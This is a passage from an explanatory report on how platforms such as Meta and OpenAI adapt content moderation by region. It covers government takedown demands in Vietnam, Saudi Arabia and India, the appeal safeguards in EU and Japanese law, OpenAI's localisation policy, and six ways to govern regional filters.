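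People whose posts disappear often can't find out who was responsible. In the cases Iyer describes, Meta's notices mentioned only a "legal request" or an "automated system" and offered no appeal. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders makes the same complaint in *Video report on land earmarked for a data centre disappears from Instagram*, objecting that the journalists behind the video received no justification and had no opportunity to challenge the decision.

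### Bargaining in Vietnam and Saudi Arabia

Companies sometimes comply with only part of a government's demand. In August 2026, Vietnam's Ministry of Public Security demanded that Meta restrict 100 Facebook pages and profiles linked to activists and political organisations abroad. The ministry cited a 2025 cybersecurity law and the penal code, and Meta faced possible restrictions on its services in Vietnam. Meta's *Case studies* says that none of the content broke the Community Standards. Meta temporarily blocked access in Vietnam to 23 of the pages and profiles and took no action on the other 77.

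The ministry also wanted Meta to change the Threads algorithm to limit the spread of posts about a 2025 traffic incident. Meta removed certain topics from the Trending Now list in Vietnam, saying it did so to keep Threads available there. Users could still find the posts by searching. A count of restricted posts might not include this kind of change, though the change could affect what people see more than removing a few posts would.

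Saudi Arabia's communications regulator reported 183 accounts and pages to Meta, some of which contained political satire, news about regional conflicts or content the regulator considered offensive to religion. Meta removed 92 for breaking its Community Standards and blocked the other 91 in Saudi Arabia. The 92 removals may have been correct under Meta's rules, but they show that a government report can also lead to removal under a single global standard. Such removals apply beyond the country that made the report, and Meta does not count them as restrictions under local law.

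### Legal safeguards in the EU and Japan

The EU's Digital Services Act also lets national law affect what people see. Under Article 9, courts and authorities can order a platform to act against content that is illegal under EU law or under national law that complies with it, as Meta's *DSA Transparency Report* (2025) summarises. Germany can therefore enforce its ban on Holocaust denial even if some other member states have no such ban.

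The Act sets conditions that the Goa police complaint would not have met. An order must explain why the content is illegal, identify the issuing authority, give enough information to locate the content, such as a web address, and describe how to challenge the order. It must not cover more territory than is strictly necessary. The platform must normally tell the affected user about the order and the options for redress.

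Users can also complain about a platform's own decisions. Article 20 requires most platforms to provide a free complaints system and bars them from deciding complaints by automated means alone, and Article 21 lets users take a dispute to a certified outside body. The largest platforms must consider regional and linguistic differences when they assess risks, and must report the accuracy of their automated moderation for each official EU language. These reports could reveal a filter that works well in German and badly in Maltese, but they don't help speakers of Tamil or Arabic, which are not official EU languages.

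These rights are useful only if people can exercise them easily. In November 2026, Meta avoided an EU fine by promising to simplify its system for reporting illegal posts. CNA's *Meta avoids EU fine after pledge to make reporting illicit posts easier* (2026) quotes the EU's technology chief saying people would no longer need "to click up to 20 times".

Japan's Information Distribution Platform Act, in force since April 2025, also differs from India's rules in that it focuses on people whose rights a post has violated, for example through defamation, rather than on speedy compliance with government orders. Large platforms must publish their standards for removing posts, investigate complaints and generally respond within seven days. They must also notify anyone whose post they remove. A week leaves time for someone who understands Japanese to read the post in context, which three hours may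 not.

The complaint procedures in both laws mainly cover content that users post. They offer little to someone whose chatbot refuses to write a flyer, because there is no post to restore and often no record of who chose the restriction.

### OpenAI's policy on national versions

OpenAI has published a policy on how national versions of its chatbot may differ. Its *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks rules by how difficult they are to override. In OpenAI's own consumer products, localisation may change only the lowest level, "guidelines", which covers defaults such as tone and style. OpenAI's *Our approach to localization* says that the Model Spec's rules apply wherever the company deploys its models and limit what anyone can change.

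The policy makes an exception for legal compliance, and its wording doesn't distinguish between a law against selling weapons and a law against insulting a king. OpenAI promises more transparency when it significantly changes a model's behaviour because of local law, particularly if the change could affect fundamental human rights. That would address one of the Oversight Board's complaints, provided the company tells users which answers the law has affected.

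OpenAI plans to start its OpenAI for Countries programme with ten projects with individual countries or regions. If its main partner in a country is the government, officials will probably find it easier than opposition parties or minorities to tell OpenAI what they consider local norms. The Model Spec's limits are therefore most important where a government is also a customer.

### Six ways to govern a regional filter

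Companies could combine several of these approaches.

| Option | Who decides | What changes in the filter | Who can appeal | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global rule with country-level blocking | The company writes the rule, and authorities or courts identify illegal content | A list of blocked items for each country, while the global rule stays the same | The company, and users if they receive a notice and local law allows it | Governments expand the list, especially if blocking is automatic |
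| Regional policy annexes | The company's policy staff | The written rule that moderators or the model apply | Users, if the annex is public | A secret annex goes further than the law |
| Regional rater quotas | The company sets the quotas, and the recruited raters judge the content | The training labels | Users can contest a removal, but not the labels behind it | The local majority outvotes local minorities |
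| Local advisory bodies | Appointed members advise, and the company usually has the final say | Rules, examples and thresholds | Users, if the body hears individual cases | The government or local elites choose the members |
| User-set controls | Each user, within the company's limits | The threshold or categories for that user's feed | Users can change their own settings, and victims of abuse can report it | Hiding a threat from some readers doesn't protect its target |
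| Human-rights minimum with local variation above it | The company or an outside body sets the minimum, and a regional process decides the rest | Regional rules, except for protections that nobody may remove | Users, ideally to an independent body | A government threatens to block a service that upholds the minimum |

Most of these options offer no protection against a government order. If Indian raters had judged the video of the woman clinging to a pole to be harmless, a filter trained on their labels would have left it online, but the authorities could still have ordered it removed. User settings would not have helped either, because users can't choose to see something that Meta has blocked nationwide.

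Rater quotas and advisory bodies are more useful when the company doesn't understand local opinion. TikTok could have used them to find out whether Turkish users objected to two men holding hands. Their value depends heavily on who selects the members. A body of ministry officials and religious leaders might answer very differently from a random sample of residents, and neither group would necessarily include anyone gay.

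An advisory body may also have little effect. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company has committed to implementing 80% of the Oversight Board's 326 recommendations or exploring whether it can. Because this figure includes recommendations Meta has only promised to explore, it doesn't show how much influence the Board has. However, the Board's decisions on individual posts are binding on Meta. A regional body with the same power could protect users better than one that only gives advice.

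A human-rights minimum is the only option that gives the company a stated reason to refuse an order. Under such a rule, it could accept a ban on gambling advertisements in Indonesia and resist a ban on criticising the police. But if it refuses, it may lose access to the country, and users would then lose the service altogether. Meta compromised over the 100 Vietnamese pages and profiles. It left 77 available in Vietnam, and the people running the other 23 lost their audience there, at least temporarily.

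### Disclosure and appeal

A single standard also reflects somebody's norms, and sometimes a government's, which gives supporters of regional adaptation a good answer to the charge that it helps governments. American counterterrorism law, for example, affected what residents of Gaza could say through Meta's ban on praising Hamas, although Meta had not adapted its rules for the United States or Gaza.

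India's 5.44 million restrictions also weaken the case for a single standard, because all of them took place on platforms with a worldwide rulebook. A uniform policy may stop officials from rewriting the rules, as platform staff told Elswah and colleagues, but it can't stop them from ordering exceptions. Meta could have let Indian users help write its policies on caste or nudity without giving the police any new power to remove videos.

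Supporters also argue that companies can limit government influence by disclosing requests and allowing appeals. Disclosure has had some success. Because Meta described the Vietnamese demands, outsiders know that the ministry asked for changes to an algorithm and that Meta rejected most requests to restrict pages. Meta has also improved its notices to users after advice from the Oversight Board. Its *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* says that notification rates for restrictions following government reports rose by 9% on Facebook over one year.

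Disclosure is weak in India, where restrictions are growing fastest. In most countries, Meta tells users which authority requested a restriction, but it doesn't in Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Hong Kong, India or Mexico, mainly because of legal obligations and regulatory considerations. India accounted for 84% of the restrictions outside Indonesia in the first half of 2026. An appeal to Meta is also of limited use if the law requires the restriction. The user then needs a court that can overturn the order, and needs to know which authority issued it.

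Better statistics would help distinguish adaptation for users from adaptation for governments. A company could report separately how many posts it removed under a regional rule that residents had helped to write, how many because a law required it, and how many after an official complained. Meta's current figures don't provide this breakdown. A regulator reported the 92 Saudi accounts and pages that broke Meta's global rules, but they are absent from its count of local-law restrictions. The Oversight Board has asked Meta to publish separate counts of government requests over alleged breaches of the Community Standards and over alleged breaches of national law.
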